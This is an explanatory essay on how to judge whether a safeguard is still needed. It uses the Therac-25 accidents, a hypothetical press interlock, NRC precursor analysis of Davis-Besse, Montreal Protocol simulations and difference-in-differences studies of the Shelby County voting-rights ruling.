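The March 1986 accident in Tyler shows how one error got past several safeguards. The operator corrected an "x" to an "e", and the software showed that the beam was ready. The overdose then overwhelmed the chambers that measured radiation, so the display showed only 6 of the 202 units she had requested as delivered. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain. She was used to harmless stops (a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose faults on some days), and she pressed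 the key to proceed. The machine fired again. The intercom also happened to be broken and the video monitor unplugged that day, but the false reading and her response to it both followed from the original error.

AECL had already received warnings. After the Hamilton accident, it blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position and changed the design, though it couldn't reproduce the fault. It then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL got this figure by multiplying the switch's failure probability by those of other interlocks, which left out the software. At Yakima, staff who saw a patient's strange burns cited the figure as a reason not to suspect the machine.

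An independent consultant and the Canadian radiation regulator both asked for a check on the turntable that didn't depend on the computer. AECL didn't install one until after the last accident, which had a different software cause from the Tyler error. A counter that could hold values only up to 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable. Fixing the Tyler error would not have prevented that accident, but an independent check could have.

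In 1987 AECL recalled the machines and added hardware, including a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse and an independent sensor for the turntable. According to *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003), nobody reported another accident with the machines after that. There had been six accidents in twenty months, so the lack of later reports is more informative than usual. But AECL changed the software and the instructions at the same time, so we can't tell from this how much of the improvement was due to the hardware.

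### What could AECL have checked?

AECL could have begun on paper, without finding a single bug, by assuming that the software would at some point give the worst possible command and asking what else would keep the beam off. On the Therac-20, the hardware circuits would have done so. For the Therac-25, the engineers would have needed something that didn't rely on the same computer, and they had nothing adequate for a misplaced turntable. Leveson and Turner recommend treating software as one component and never designing a system in which a single software error can be catastrophic.

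Testing alone might not have been enough. AECL told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote afterwards that tests were unlikely to find every error that depended on an operator acting at a precise moment.

A more targeted test could still have found the Tyler error. AECL could have asked hospitals how often the Therac-20's fuses blew, then had people make and correct typing mistakes at different speeds, with no patient in the room. Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, did much the same after the second accident there. He and the operator found that the fault appeared only when she edited quickly, and he had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. An AECL engineer who tried the next day couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to hurry.

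AECL was still making the same mistake in 1986, when Therac-25 users held their first meeting. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock to check the current from the machine's electron gun, and AECL called it redundant. The interlock might have been redundant if another device would have stopped the same overdoses without depending on the machine's software.

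## What can be learned while the safeguard stays in place?

The manager can learn a good deal about the press without taking the interlock off. The number of injuries the interlock prevents in a year is roughly

demands per year × chance that a demand would injure someone without the interlock × chance that the interlock stops it

In the invented example so far, a press that needs its interlock has 0.1 demands a year. Each would injure someone if not stopped, and the interlock stops 95% of them, so it prevents 0.095 injuries a year. The manager can't use an injury log to separate the demand rate, the chance that a demand would cause injury, and the share of demands the interlock stops, but can estimate each from other evidence while the interlock stays on.

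### Counting demands

The most useful step is to record demands, the times a hand triggers the interlock, as well as injuries. The interlock already senses the hand, so the factory may only need to add a counter.

With the same figures, ten years without a demand would lower the manager's belief that the interlock is needed from 50% to 27%, while a single genuine demand in that time would raise it to 97%. After thirty years without a demand, the belief would fall to about 5%, and the manager would have a strong argument for removal.

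The Therac-20's blown fuses could have served as a log of the errors its safeguards caught, if anyone had worked out sooner what was blowing them. AI developers keep the same kind of log when they count the forbidden actions their agents attempt as well as those they complete.

Real logs also include false stops. An oily sensor can halt the press, and the counter records that stop the same way as one caused by a hand. With two false stops a year, the manager should expect about 20 stops in ten years from a press that doesn't need its interlock and about 21 from one that does. A log of 21 stops would raise the manager's belief that the interlock is needed from 50% to only 51%.

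So someone has to look into each stop, perhaps by watching a video of it, and even a few mistakes matter. If a technician wrongly attributes one false stop in twenty to a hand, those mistakes alone will add about one "genuine" demand to the log every ten years. Finding exactly one in that time would then slightly lower the manager's belief that the interlock is needed, to 42%, because a press that needed it should have about two in its log.

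Not every stop prevents an injury. The interlock trips whenever a hand is inside, even if the ram has only just risen and the operator has plenty of time to withdraw. If only one stop in ten would have ended in an injury, ten stops in the log represent one injury prevented. Another safeguard might also have stopped the ram if the interlock hadn't.

The hardest problem is that a safeguard can deter the behavior that would show it is needed. If the press takes ten minutes to restart after the interlock trips, and the supervisor wants to know why, operators will soon learn to clear jams with a hook, and the log will stay empty. If the interlock deters nine reaches in ten, demands on a press that needs it will fall to 0.01 a year. Ten years without a demand will then lower the manager's belief that the press needs the interlock only to about 48%, which is hardly better than the injury log can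 do. Counts of the voting changes that US officials blocked have the same weakness, since a local government that expects a refusal may never propose the change.

Operators can also come to rely on a safeguard and take less care, so that it is triggered more often. An estimate from the log of how many injuries would follow the safeguard's removal would then be too high, at least once operators had relearned their caution.

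The manager can partly get around this by counting jams instead of the times someone reaches in, because a jam is a reason to reach in whether or not anybody does. An empty log of demands is convincing if the new feeder never jams, but if it jams every week and nobody ever reaches in, the manager should find out why before removing the safeguard.

### How close did it come?

A count treats all demands alike, but some come much closer to harm than others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a programme for estimating how close they come. In 1978 a review committee urged the agency to make more use of operating data, and an inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island reached much the same conclusion. The NRC set up the programme in response, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

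The programme's analysts have a model of each plant, which lists events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, the safeguards that would have to fail before the reactor core was damaged, and the probability of each failure. Demand logs help analysts estimate these probabilities. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's early analysts used the failures that had occurred at plants and the number of times that tests and real events had required the equipment to work.

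When something goes wrong at a plant, the analysts enter it in the model as having happened, leave everything else at its usual probability, and calculate one of two numbers.

After an event such as a power cut, analysts calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, which is the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor core. The same reasoning applies to a press with a gate, a two-hand control and an interlock, each of which fails one time in ten. If a hand got past the gate and the control before the interlock stopped the ram, the chance of injury at that point was 10%, because only the interlock was left to prevent it.

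If equipment was broken but wasn't needed during that time, they calculate the *increase in core damage probability* over the time it was broken. If the gate had been stuck open for a year, the expected number of accidents in that year would have risen from 0.001 to 0.01, an increase of 0.009, even though the injury log would almost certainly still be blank.

The NRC calls an event a *precursor* if the result is at least one in a million, and a *significant precursor* if it is at least one in a thousand. In recent years, its contractor has fully reviewed 100 to 200 plant reports a year and set aside about 85% of them at the first stage.

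The NRC estimated a number of the first kind after a storm at the Catawba plant in February 1996. A transformer shorted out and the second reactor lost its outside power. The emergency diesel generators started, but the breaker connecting one of them to its circuit failed to close, and operators took nearly two and a half hours to close it. The NRC put the chance of core damage at two in a thousand.

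### The hole at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found leaks in three of the nozzles through which the control rods enter the reactor vessel. One nozzle came loose while they were repairing it. Corrosion from the leak had eaten through the vessel's steel head, which was more than six inches thick, and left only a thin stainless steel lining to hold the pressure over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure by itself. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) cites the owner's conclusion that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an official lessons-learned note, the workers found the cavity by chance.

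If the lining had burst, the water that cools the core would have escaped. Emergency pumps were meant to replace it, first from a tank and then by recirculating the spilled water from a sump. But later that year engineers also found that loose coatings and debris could have clogged the screen over the sump, and that debris in the water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. Both faults dated from the plant's construction.

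The NRC's analysts modelled the three faults together over the year before the discovery.

| Size of leak | Usual probability per year | Probability with the damaged head | Chance that debris impairs the sump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.000005 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.00004 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Small | 0.0005 | 0.17 | 0.003 |

The analysts concluded that the faults had raised the probability of core damage in that year by about 6 in 1,000. Most of this increase came from the possibility of a large leak followed by a clogged sump. They gave the pumps a four in five chance of failing with an impaired sump, so this sequence contributes about 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.0048.

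The sump problem seemed minor when the analysts considered it alone. Their best estimates of the added risk were a few in a million, assuming leaks occurred at their usual frequency. The problem became serious because the hole in the head made the plant far more likely to need the sump.

The figure of 6 in 1,000 is uncertain because the leak probabilities depend on experts' judgements about how fast the cavity had grown. The analysts had no proper uncertainty distribution for the total. When they varied their assumptions about the sump, using the damaged-head leak frequencies, the result ranged from several in 1,000 to nearly one in ten.

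Even so, the analysis is far more informative than the plant's accident record, which included no core damage and would have been the same if the head had been sound. An engineer can also use such a model to estimate the effect of removing a safeguard, by setting its chance of failure to 100% and seeing how much the risk rises.

The answer is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model, though. The standard figure for a large leak was five in a million per year, while the NRC's later estimate for Davis-Besse was 6,000 times higher. Anyone who had used the standard figure in 2001 to decide whether the plant needed its sump would have badly underestimated the sump's value, because that figure didn't account for the hole.

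There had been signs of trouble. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff had to clean corrosion and boric acid deposits from the plant's air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years when no cleaning was needed. The owner, FirstEnergy, later acknowledged that its staff had recognised the problems but not what they meant together.

### Why near misses reassure people

A *near miss* is an event that comes close to causing harm but doesn't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees, and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure, or a near miss. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one. Only the manager whose project failed got significantly different ratings.

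In further experiments, people who had information about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from reasoning, so one can change without the other.

How people respond to a near miss also depends on how it is described. In *Interpreting near misses*, Peter Sandman describes later work by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin that separates "resilient" near misses, in which good work seems to have prevented the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, in which luck did. People who hear the resilient version take substantially fewer precautions. Those who hear the vulnerable version are no more careful than people who hear of no near miss, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use near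 misses as warnings.

Sandman, who advises organisations on how to talk about risk, doesn't think this reassurance is always foolish. Safety professionals usually believe they know how often a dangerous act ends in an accident, so they take more near misses as a sign of more danger. Other people may have no idea how often it does, so each time they get away with the act they have a little more evidence that it is fairly safe. Sandman admits that he has found no study testing this explanation. It also doesn't fit Dillon and Tinsley's results very well, because someone learning in this way should have lowered the estimate as well as feeling safer.

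People who reason as Sandman describes also need to count how many near misses occur. Imagine two presses without interlocks, and an observer who starts with no opinion about how often a near miss turns into an injury. Over ten years, one press has had a hundred near misses and no injuries, and the other has had one near miss and no injuries. The rule that gave an 11 in 12 chance of an eleventh success after ten gives a chance that the next near miss injures someone of 1 in 102 on the first press and 1 in 3 on the second. But the first press has ten near misses a year, so the observer should expect about 0.1 injuries a year from it, about three times as many as from the second.

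An interception, such as the ram stopping an inch above someone's fingers, shows the manager that the press's interlock works and is probably needed. It would be a mistake to conclude that the press is safe and the interlock can be removed.

Hindsight causes the opposite mistake. Sandman notes that after a tank explodes, investigators look for earlier near misses and nearly always find some, but they seldom check whether tanks that didn't explode had just as many. A trend in near misses can also mislead. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research finding that people at NASA recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety. A factory that starts taking safety seriously may therefore report more near misses even though its presses are no more dangerous. The NRC's method avoids some of these problems because its analysts must put a number on each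 event, whether or not it felt like a success.

### Testing the mechanism

The manager still needs to know how likely the interlock is to work when a hand is in the press. To find out, a technician can run a *proof test*, which is a demand created on purpose, such as pushing a dummy hand into the press.

The tests have to be regular, because an interlock can fail without anyone noticing. If an interlock fails on average once in ten years, and a technician tests it every year and repairs it if it has failed, it will be out of action about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would cut this to 0.4%. If nobody tests it for ten years, there is a 63% chance that it will have failed by the end, and the injury log may look no different.

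The NRC allows for this. If an emergency generator fails its monthly test, NRC analysts may have to assume that it had not been working since the last test it passed. In another NRC example, a reactor shuts down without needing one of its backup cooling systems. The system fails a test 20 days later, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked during the shutdown either.

A failed test can give the manager the missing comparison. Suppose a technician finds that someone cut the interlock's wires six years ago. The factory then has six years of records from a press without a working interlock. If nobody was hurt, the manager's belief that the press needs the interlock should fall from 50% to about 36%. It should fall by less if the operators thought the interlock was working and were still taking care not to trip it.

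In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately cause the failure that a safeguard is supposed to catch, in conditions where it can do no harm. AECL could have put the Therac-25's turntable in the wrong position, with no patient in the room, and checked whether anything kept the beam off. Davis-Besse's owner had the plant's high-pressure pumps tested with debris in the water, under NRC oversight, and the pumps failed fairly quickly, which a test with clean water could not have revealed. But engineers can only inject faults they have thought of, and few would have thought to test what happens when an operator corrects a typing mistake within eight seconds.

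Medicine has a similar distinction. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that, to establish a cause, health researchers normally need evidence that the suspected cause changes how often an illness occurs and evidence of a mechanism by which it could. Antibodies in a vaccinated child's blood are evidence of a mechanism, since they can stop an infection, but doctors can't learn from them how likely the child is to be exposed to the virus.

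The same is true of the press. A safeguard that fails every mechanism test protects nobody, so testing can show that it is useless. But passing doesn't show that it is needed, because the technician created every situation in which it had to act.

### Modelling the world without it

Some safeguards have no demands to count. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by preventing the production of harmful chemicals, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists can't observe an atmosphere in which countries kept making these chemicals, so they have to simulate one to estimate what the protocol prevented.

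*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which no country had regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. Its model calculates radiation, chemistry and air movement together. This matters because ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Losing ozone therefore changes temperatures and winds, which affect how much more ozone disappears.

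In the simulation, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The real Antarctic ozone hole is seasonal, but the simulated world eventually had large losses over both poles all year. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled in summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

In the tropics, by contrast, ozone in the lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. Rising air had gradually cooled the region until it was cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Someone who monitored only that layer would have had decades of reassuring measurements before the collapse.

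*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young et al., 2021) extended the comparison to plants, which ultraviolet radiation damages. The study linked models of ozone, climate, plant growth and the carbon cycle to compare worlds with and without the treaty. By the last two decades of this century, plants and soils in the world without it held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon. The extra carbon dioxide left in the air could have added 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5°C, most of which would have come from the CFCs themselves, which are powerful greenhouse gases.

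A simulation of a world without the treaty is credible partly because scientists established the mechanism separately. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, and laboratory measurements and observations of the atmosphere later confirmed it. Researchers can also run the model with the treaty in force and check the result against the real atmosphere, then change only the emissions. The most surprising result, the collapse of ozone over the tropics, depends on a kind of chemistry that scientists have already observed over Antarctica.

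Some inputs are much less certain. Young and colleagues didn't know exactly how strongly ultraviolet radiation slows plant growth, so they tried a range of strengths and reported a range of results. Readers can see from the range how much the answer depends on this assumption, which they couldn't see from a single figure.

The least certain assumption in both studies is that CFC use would have grown by 3% a year for the rest of the simulation, because that depends on how people would have behaved. At that rate, production in 2065 would be about twelve times its 1980 level, whereas at 1% it would little more than double. Companies might have switched to other chemicals anyway, and governments would surely have reacted as the ozone disappeared. Young, quoted in Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, hoped that the world would never really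 have reached the state his team simulated. Atmospheric chemistry can't help predict these human responses. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did, and that he had been naive about the politics.

The simulations are therefore strong evidence that uncontrolled growth in CFCs would have been disastrous, but weaker evidence of how much of that damage the treaty prevented. If countries would have acted ten years later without the treaty, it prevented only the damage that a ten-year delay would have caused.

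These models also describe a world that never had the safeguard, but anyone proposing to remove one needs to know what would happen if it ended now. Manufacturers have had decades to develop substitutes for CFCs, and many might keep using the substitutes if the treaty lapsed. Similarly, a press that once needed an interlock may now have a feeder that keeps workers' hands out of it. To estimate the effect of repeal, modellers would have to start from today's factories and prices and work out who would go back to making CFCs.

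## What can comparison with places that lack the safeguard show?

Scientists had to simulate a world without the Montreal Protocol because there is only one ozone layer. But many safeguards cover a smaller area, such as a city or province, so researchers can compare what happens in a place that gives up a safeguard with what happens in one that keeps it.

### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose two provinces, North and South, both require interlocks on presses, and then North repeals its rule. The figures below are invented and show injuries per year for every 1,000 presses.

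| | Before the repeal | After the repeal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (repealed the rule) | 5 | 12 | +7 |
| South (kept the rule) | 4 | 6 | +2 |

An inspector who looked only at North would conclude that the repeal caused seven extra injuries. But injuries also rose in South, where the rule stayed the same, so something else was probably pushing them up, perhaps longer shifts. An inspector who compared the provinces only after the repeal would find a difference of six, although North was already slightly more dangerous beforehand. *Difference-in-differences* corrects for both problems by taking the change in the place that removed the safeguard and subtracting the change in the place that kept it:

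effect of removal = (North after − North before) − (South after − South before)

= (12 − 5) − (6 − 4) = 5

The answer is right only if injuries in North would have risen by two, as they did in South, had North kept its rule. Statisticians call this assumption *parallel trends*. It is weaker than the one a manager makes when relying on old logs from one factory, because other things can change as long as they affect both provinces equally.

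Nobody can test this assumption directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened if North had kept its rule. Researchers usually check whether injuries in the two places rose and fell together in earlier years. That helps, but if North's factories happened to buy faster presses in the year of the repeal, the earlier records would still match and the comparison would give the wrong answer. North's reason for the repeal also matters. If it repealed the rule because injuries were falling quickly, it may already have been on a different path from its neighbour.

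The method also assumes no *spillover*, meaning that one province's rule doesn't affect injuries in the other. Suppose manufacturers sell the same presses in both provinces and keep fitting interlocks to most of them because South requires it. If four in five of North's presses still have interlocks, the comparison will show about one extra injury instead of five. People in North might conclude that their province never needed interlocks, even though most of its presses were fitted with them.

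### Calgary, Edmonton and the year 2000

Calgary stopped adding fluoride to its drinking water in 2011 and started again in 2025. Edmonton, a city of similar size in the same province, added fluoride throughout. Lindsay McLaren, a public health researcher, and her colleagues compared the teeth of second-grade schoolchildren in the two cities before and after Calgary stopped. Decay in baby teeth increased in both cities, but more in Calgary. Anyone who looked only at Calgary would have attributed the whole increase to the lack of fluoride. Subtracting Edmonton's increase removes the effect of anything that made teeth worse in both cities, such as a change in diet.

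However, if decay was already rising faster in Calgary before 2011, some of the extra decay would have happened anyway. Spillover is less of a concern because people mostly drink their own city's water. Children in both cities could also use fluoride toothpaste, so the comparison measures only the extra protection from fluoride in the water. Calgary's return to fluoridation allows a second comparison. If the lack of fluoride caused the difference between the cities, the difference should shrink, though it will be years before seven-year-olds in Calgary have drunk fluoridated water all their lives.

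Spillover is a much bigger problem with the year-2000 bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so engineers feared that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900. Some countries spent little on repairs and had few serious failures, as did some that spent heavily. But the countries that spent little used software that others had already repaired, so they had much of the safeguard without paying for it. Some may also have relied less on computers. This weakens the sceptics' argument that the similar outcomes showed the money had been wasted.

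The sceptics' comparison therefore can't show that the repairs were unnecessary, though spillover doesn't show that all the spending was worthwhile. A better test would be whether, among organisations that had written their own programs, those that left the bug in place had more failures than those that fixed it. No outside supplier could have fixed these programs for them.

### Federal approval for new voting rules

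In 2013 the US Supreme Court ended a safeguard that covered some parts of the country, and researchers have since been comparing those parts with others that never had it.

Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, when officials across the South were keeping Black citizens from voting. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) reports that only 7% of Black citizens of voting age in Mississippi were registered that spring. Section 2 of the act bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide, and people can sue under it. But lawsuits had already proved slow, and the rulings they produced were easy to evade. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg gives an example in her dissent in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). In 1927, the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that barred Black voters from primary elections, then had to reject new versions of the same exclusion in 1944 and 1953.

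Section 5 therefore required some places to get federal approval, called *preclearance*, before changing any voting rule. A state or town could send its proposal to the Justice Department, which had 60 days to respond, or ask a federal court in Washington to approve it. The department approved the change unless it found that the purpose or effect was to deny or weaken people's right to vote because of their race.

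A formula in Section 4 determined which places needed preclearance. It originally covered places that had used literacy tests or similar devices and had low voter registration or turnout in 1964, and Congress added more in 1970 and 1975. By 2013 preclearance applied to nine whole states and parts of six others. It was meant to last five years, but Congress renewed it four times, most recently in 2006 for 25 years. A place could leave by showing that it had complied with the act for ten years and had worked to stop the harassment of voters, and nearly 200 did.

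Shelby County, Alabama, challenged the system, and in June 2013 the Court struck down the formula by five votes to four. Preclearance is still law, but it has applied almost nowhere since, because Congress has not agreed on a new formula.

### The umbrella and the chemotherapy

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, called preclearance "strong medicine". It made states ask permission to pass their own laws, and it treated some states differently from others. Exceptional conditions had justified this in 1965, but the majority held that they no longer existed. By 2009 the racial gap in registration and turnout was smaller in the six states originally covered than nationwide, and in 2012 Black turnout exceeded white turnout in five of them. The coverage formula still relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s.

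Ginsburg answered that this reasoning put Congress in a "catch-22". If preclearance was working, there would be little discrimination to point to, and opponents would say the law was no longer needed. If it wasn't, there would be plenty of discrimination but little reason to renew a law that had failed. Ending preclearance because conditions had improved, she wrote, was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

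Ilya Shapiro, a constitutional lawyer then at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that it was more like stopping chemotherapy when the cancer is gone. Each comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question. The turnout figures couldn't show whether officials would discriminate if they were free to, whereas someone with an umbrella can see whether it is raining and a doctor can scan for a tumour.

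Roberts's figures had the same weakness as the factory manager's injury log, because they came from states that still had the safeguard. The 2008 and 2012 elections were also unusual because Barack Obama was on the ballot. Nationally, the gap between white and Black turnout was 8 percentage points in 2010, four times the gap in 2008, according to the Brennan Center's *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022* (2024). The center is an advocacy group that wants Congress to restore preclearance.

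The majority had a stronger argument about the formula. Even if some places needed preclearance, they weren't necessarily the places on a list drawn up decades earlier. Shapiro notes that by the formula's measures, Massachusetts was the worst state in 2013 and Mississippi was a model for the nation.

Ginsburg replied by comparing covered and uncovered places. Section 2 applies everywhere, so Congress had looked at where people won lawsuits under it. Covered places had less than a quarter of the population but 56% of the successful suits since 1982, nearly four times as many per person. Preclearance should have reduced suits in those places by stopping the worst changes beforehand, so the higher rate is fairly good evidence that the risk was still greater there. It isn't conclusive, because the number of suits also depends on how many people are willing and able to sue. One appeals court judge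 objected to the existing formula but thought a narrower one, covering Alabama and a handful of other places, might be defensible.

### What falling objections can mean

The Justice Department had a record of interceptions, unlike the factory manager with a blank injury log. Komisarchik and White cite about 2,300 objections among some 400,000 changes that the department reviewed between 1982 and 2005. Ginsburg cites lower figures of 626 objections between 1982 and 2004 and more than 700 blocked changes between 1982 and 2006. The sources may be counting letters and individual changes differently, but on any of these counts the department approved more than 99% of the changes it reviewed.

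The low percentage doesn't show that preclearance was unnecessary, because the department reviewed every change, including those nobody expected to do harm. Supporters of the ruling can fairly say that reviewing every change took a lot of paperwork, since even moving a polling station from a school to a fire station needed approval.

The trend is harder to interpret. The department made 76 objections between 2000 and 2012, or about six a year, compared with about 27 a year earlier if Ginsburg's 626 objections were counted in the same way. The fall has at least four possible explanations, which lead to different predictions about what would happen once preclearance ended.

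| Possible reason for fewer objections | What we would expect after preclearance ended |
|---|---|
| Officials no longer wanted to discriminate | Few new restrictions |
| Officials expected a refusal, so they didn't propose changes | New restrictions, including kinds that nobody had submitted |
| Officials softened their proposals to get approval | Stricter versions of similar laws |
| The department had become more lenient | Little change, since it was already approving restrictions |

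Before 2013 there was some evidence for the second and third reasons, though a count of objections would not include it. Congress heard that officials had altered or withdrawn more than 800 proposals since 1982, and that many had consulted the department informally before submitting anything. South Carolina passed a voter identification law in 2011, and during the court case over its approval, state officials agreed to interpret it in a way that made voting much easier.

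But an appeal to deterrence can also become an excuse for keeping any safeguard forever, because many objections and no objections would both count in its favour. Ginsburg accepted that an unsupported claim of deterrence would not justify keeping preclearance indefinitely.

### What changed after the ruling

Within 24 hours of the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that federal review had blocked. Soon afterwards North Carolina, where preclearance had covered only some counties, passed a law that required photo identification, cut early voting and ended same-day registration. In 2016 a federal appeals court found that this law targeted Black voters with "almost surgical precision" and struck it down.

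Examples like these could be unrepresentative, so Komisarchik and White compared the nine fully covered states with the rest from 2001 to 2020. Before the ruling, both groups were adopting photo identification laws at a similar pace. Afterwards, the share of states with such a law in force rose by 44 percentage points more in the formerly covered group than elsewhere, a difference of about four of the nine states. Some of these laws later disappeared, perhaps because of lawsuits.

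These results show that preclearance had been stopping some laws. They don't fit the idea that objections had fallen only because officials in the covered states no longer wanted to pass laws the department might block. People disagree about whether preclearance was preventing harm. Shapiro points out that the Supreme Court had approved Indiana's identification law, that more than 30 states have such requirements, and that a poll found 65% of Black respondents in favour. The Justice Department had approved Georgia's law under preclearance.

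Komisarchik and White also describe two studies that bear more directly on deterrence. In 2012, researchers sent election officials questions from voters and found that officials around the country discriminated by ethnicity in their replies, except in places subject to preclearance. The department didn't review such replies, so officials there may have been more careful simply because they knew it was watching. When other researchers did a similar study after the ruling, formerly covered places no longer looked different from the rest of the country.

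The evidence on other local decisions is weaker. Compared with other counties, formerly covered counties seem to have increased the share of registered voters they removed from the rolls by about 2.3 percentage points, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. The number of poll workers per voter rose slightly, though critics of the ruling had feared it would fall.

### Four studies of turnout

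Researchers have mostly asked whether the ruling reduced voting by Black and other minority citizens relative to white citizens. Komisarchik and White use the following equation, which is difference-in-differences in a form that can handle thousands of counties and several elections:

Y_ct = α + δ_c + δ_t + τ(Preclearance_c × Shelby_t) + β′X_ct + ε_ct

Y_ct is the gap between Black and white turnout in county c in year t. The terms δ_c and δ_t account for lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections. X_ct, which only some versions include, stands for other facts about the county, such as its unemployment rate, and ε_ct is the part of the gap that the other terms don't explain. The product in brackets is 1 for a formerly covered county after the ruling and 0 otherwise, so τ is the extra change in the gap in those counties.

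Y_ct is already a difference between two groups of voters, so this is a *triple difference*. It compares Black with white voters, covered with uncovered places, and the years after the ruling with the years before.

*How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap*, by Kevin Morris and Michael Miller, summarises a study of the same question published in *The Journal of Politics*. The Brennan Center's report gives more detail on the data and method. The other two studies are *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout* (Billings, Braun and colleagues, 2023) and *Does Federal Preclearance Make a Difference* (Cirillo and Milyo, 2026).

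| Study | Data | Places compared | Change after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komisarchik and White | Voter records, 2008–2020 | Counties, weighted by Black population | White–Black gap grew 0.7 points more in covered counties, which could be chance |
| Morris and Miller | Voter records, 2008–2022 | Counties, not weighted by population | White–Black gap grew 11 points in covered counties and 6 in similar uncovered ones, 2012–2022 |
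| Billings and colleagues | Voter records, 2006–2018, registered voters only | Census blocks | Turnout fell about 1 point in blocks with more Black residents, relative to blocks with none |
| Cirillo and Milyo | National survey with turnout checked against records, 2008–2024 | States | No evidence of harm to minority turnout or registration |

The first two results are closer than they look. Given the standard error that Komisarchik and White report, the extra growth in the gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.9 to 2.3 points. Morris and Miller's effect of about five points is for 2022 alone, an election that Komisarchik and White didn't include. The Brennan Center puts the average effect over all the elections after the ruling at about two points, which is just inside Komisarchik and White's range.

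Komisarchik and White think the biggest reason for the remaining difference is how the studies weight counties. Suppose the turnout gap grows by three points in each of nine rural counties with 1,000 Black citizens, but doesn't grow in a tenth county, a city with 91,000. The average growth is 2.7 points if every county counts equally, but less than 0.3 points if counties are weighted by their number of Black citizens. Real counties may follow this pattern, since Morris and Miller found smaller effects in large urban counties such as Harris County, Texas, where they say officials have worked hard to keep voting accessible.

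Komisarchik and White weight by population because votes are cast by people rather than counties. They add that most states don't record voters' race, so researchers must estimate it from surnames and neighbourhoods, which is especially unreliable where few Black people live. These are good reasons if the question is how many fewer votes were cast because of the ruling. But preclearance was a review of decisions by individual counties and towns, and someone who wants to know how many of them became worse places to vote has a reason to count them equally.

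The assumption of parallel trends is also in doubt. Both county studies use three elections from before the ruling. Obama ran in two of them, and in none of the elections after it. If his candidacy raised Black turnout most in places with many Black residents, the turnout gap would have grown fastest in those places once he left, with or without preclearance. Covered counties were 16.7% Black on average, compared with 3.4% for uncovered ones. Morris and Miller therefore gave more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones in 2012. The gaps in the two groups had moved closely together before the ruling, but three elections is a short record for judging a trend.

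Another problem with their data is that the voter records come from one company up to 2012 and from another afterwards. Any distortion from this change should cancel out if it was the same in covered and uncovered places. The Brennan Center checked 94 million voters who hadn't moved between 2012 and 2014, and found the same small shift in estimated race in both groups of places.

Billings and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing blocks within the same county in the same election. In counties with many Black and Hispanic residents, they found declines 30 to 60% larger than their overall estimate. They think earlier studies could have missed the effect by averaging over places where little had changed. But they took their voters from a list compiled in 2020, so anyone removed from the rolls before then is missing. Because those are the people a purge would have harmed, the true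 loss may be larger.

Spillover could also make the estimates too small. The Brennan Center suggests that the ruling may have emboldened states that had never needed approval, and that advocates who must now watch all 50 states are more likely to miss something. The racial gap grew in uncovered places, and if the ruling caused part of that growth, difference-in-differences would subtract that part from the estimated effect.

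If preclearance was holding discrimination back, the effects of ending it should be largest in places where it had blocked something. The Brennan Center found that the white–Black gap grew by 1.8 points more in covered counties that had received an objection than in those that hadn't. The two groups of counties may have differed in other ways, but the finding suggests that a record of what a safeguard has blocked can help identify the places that most need it.

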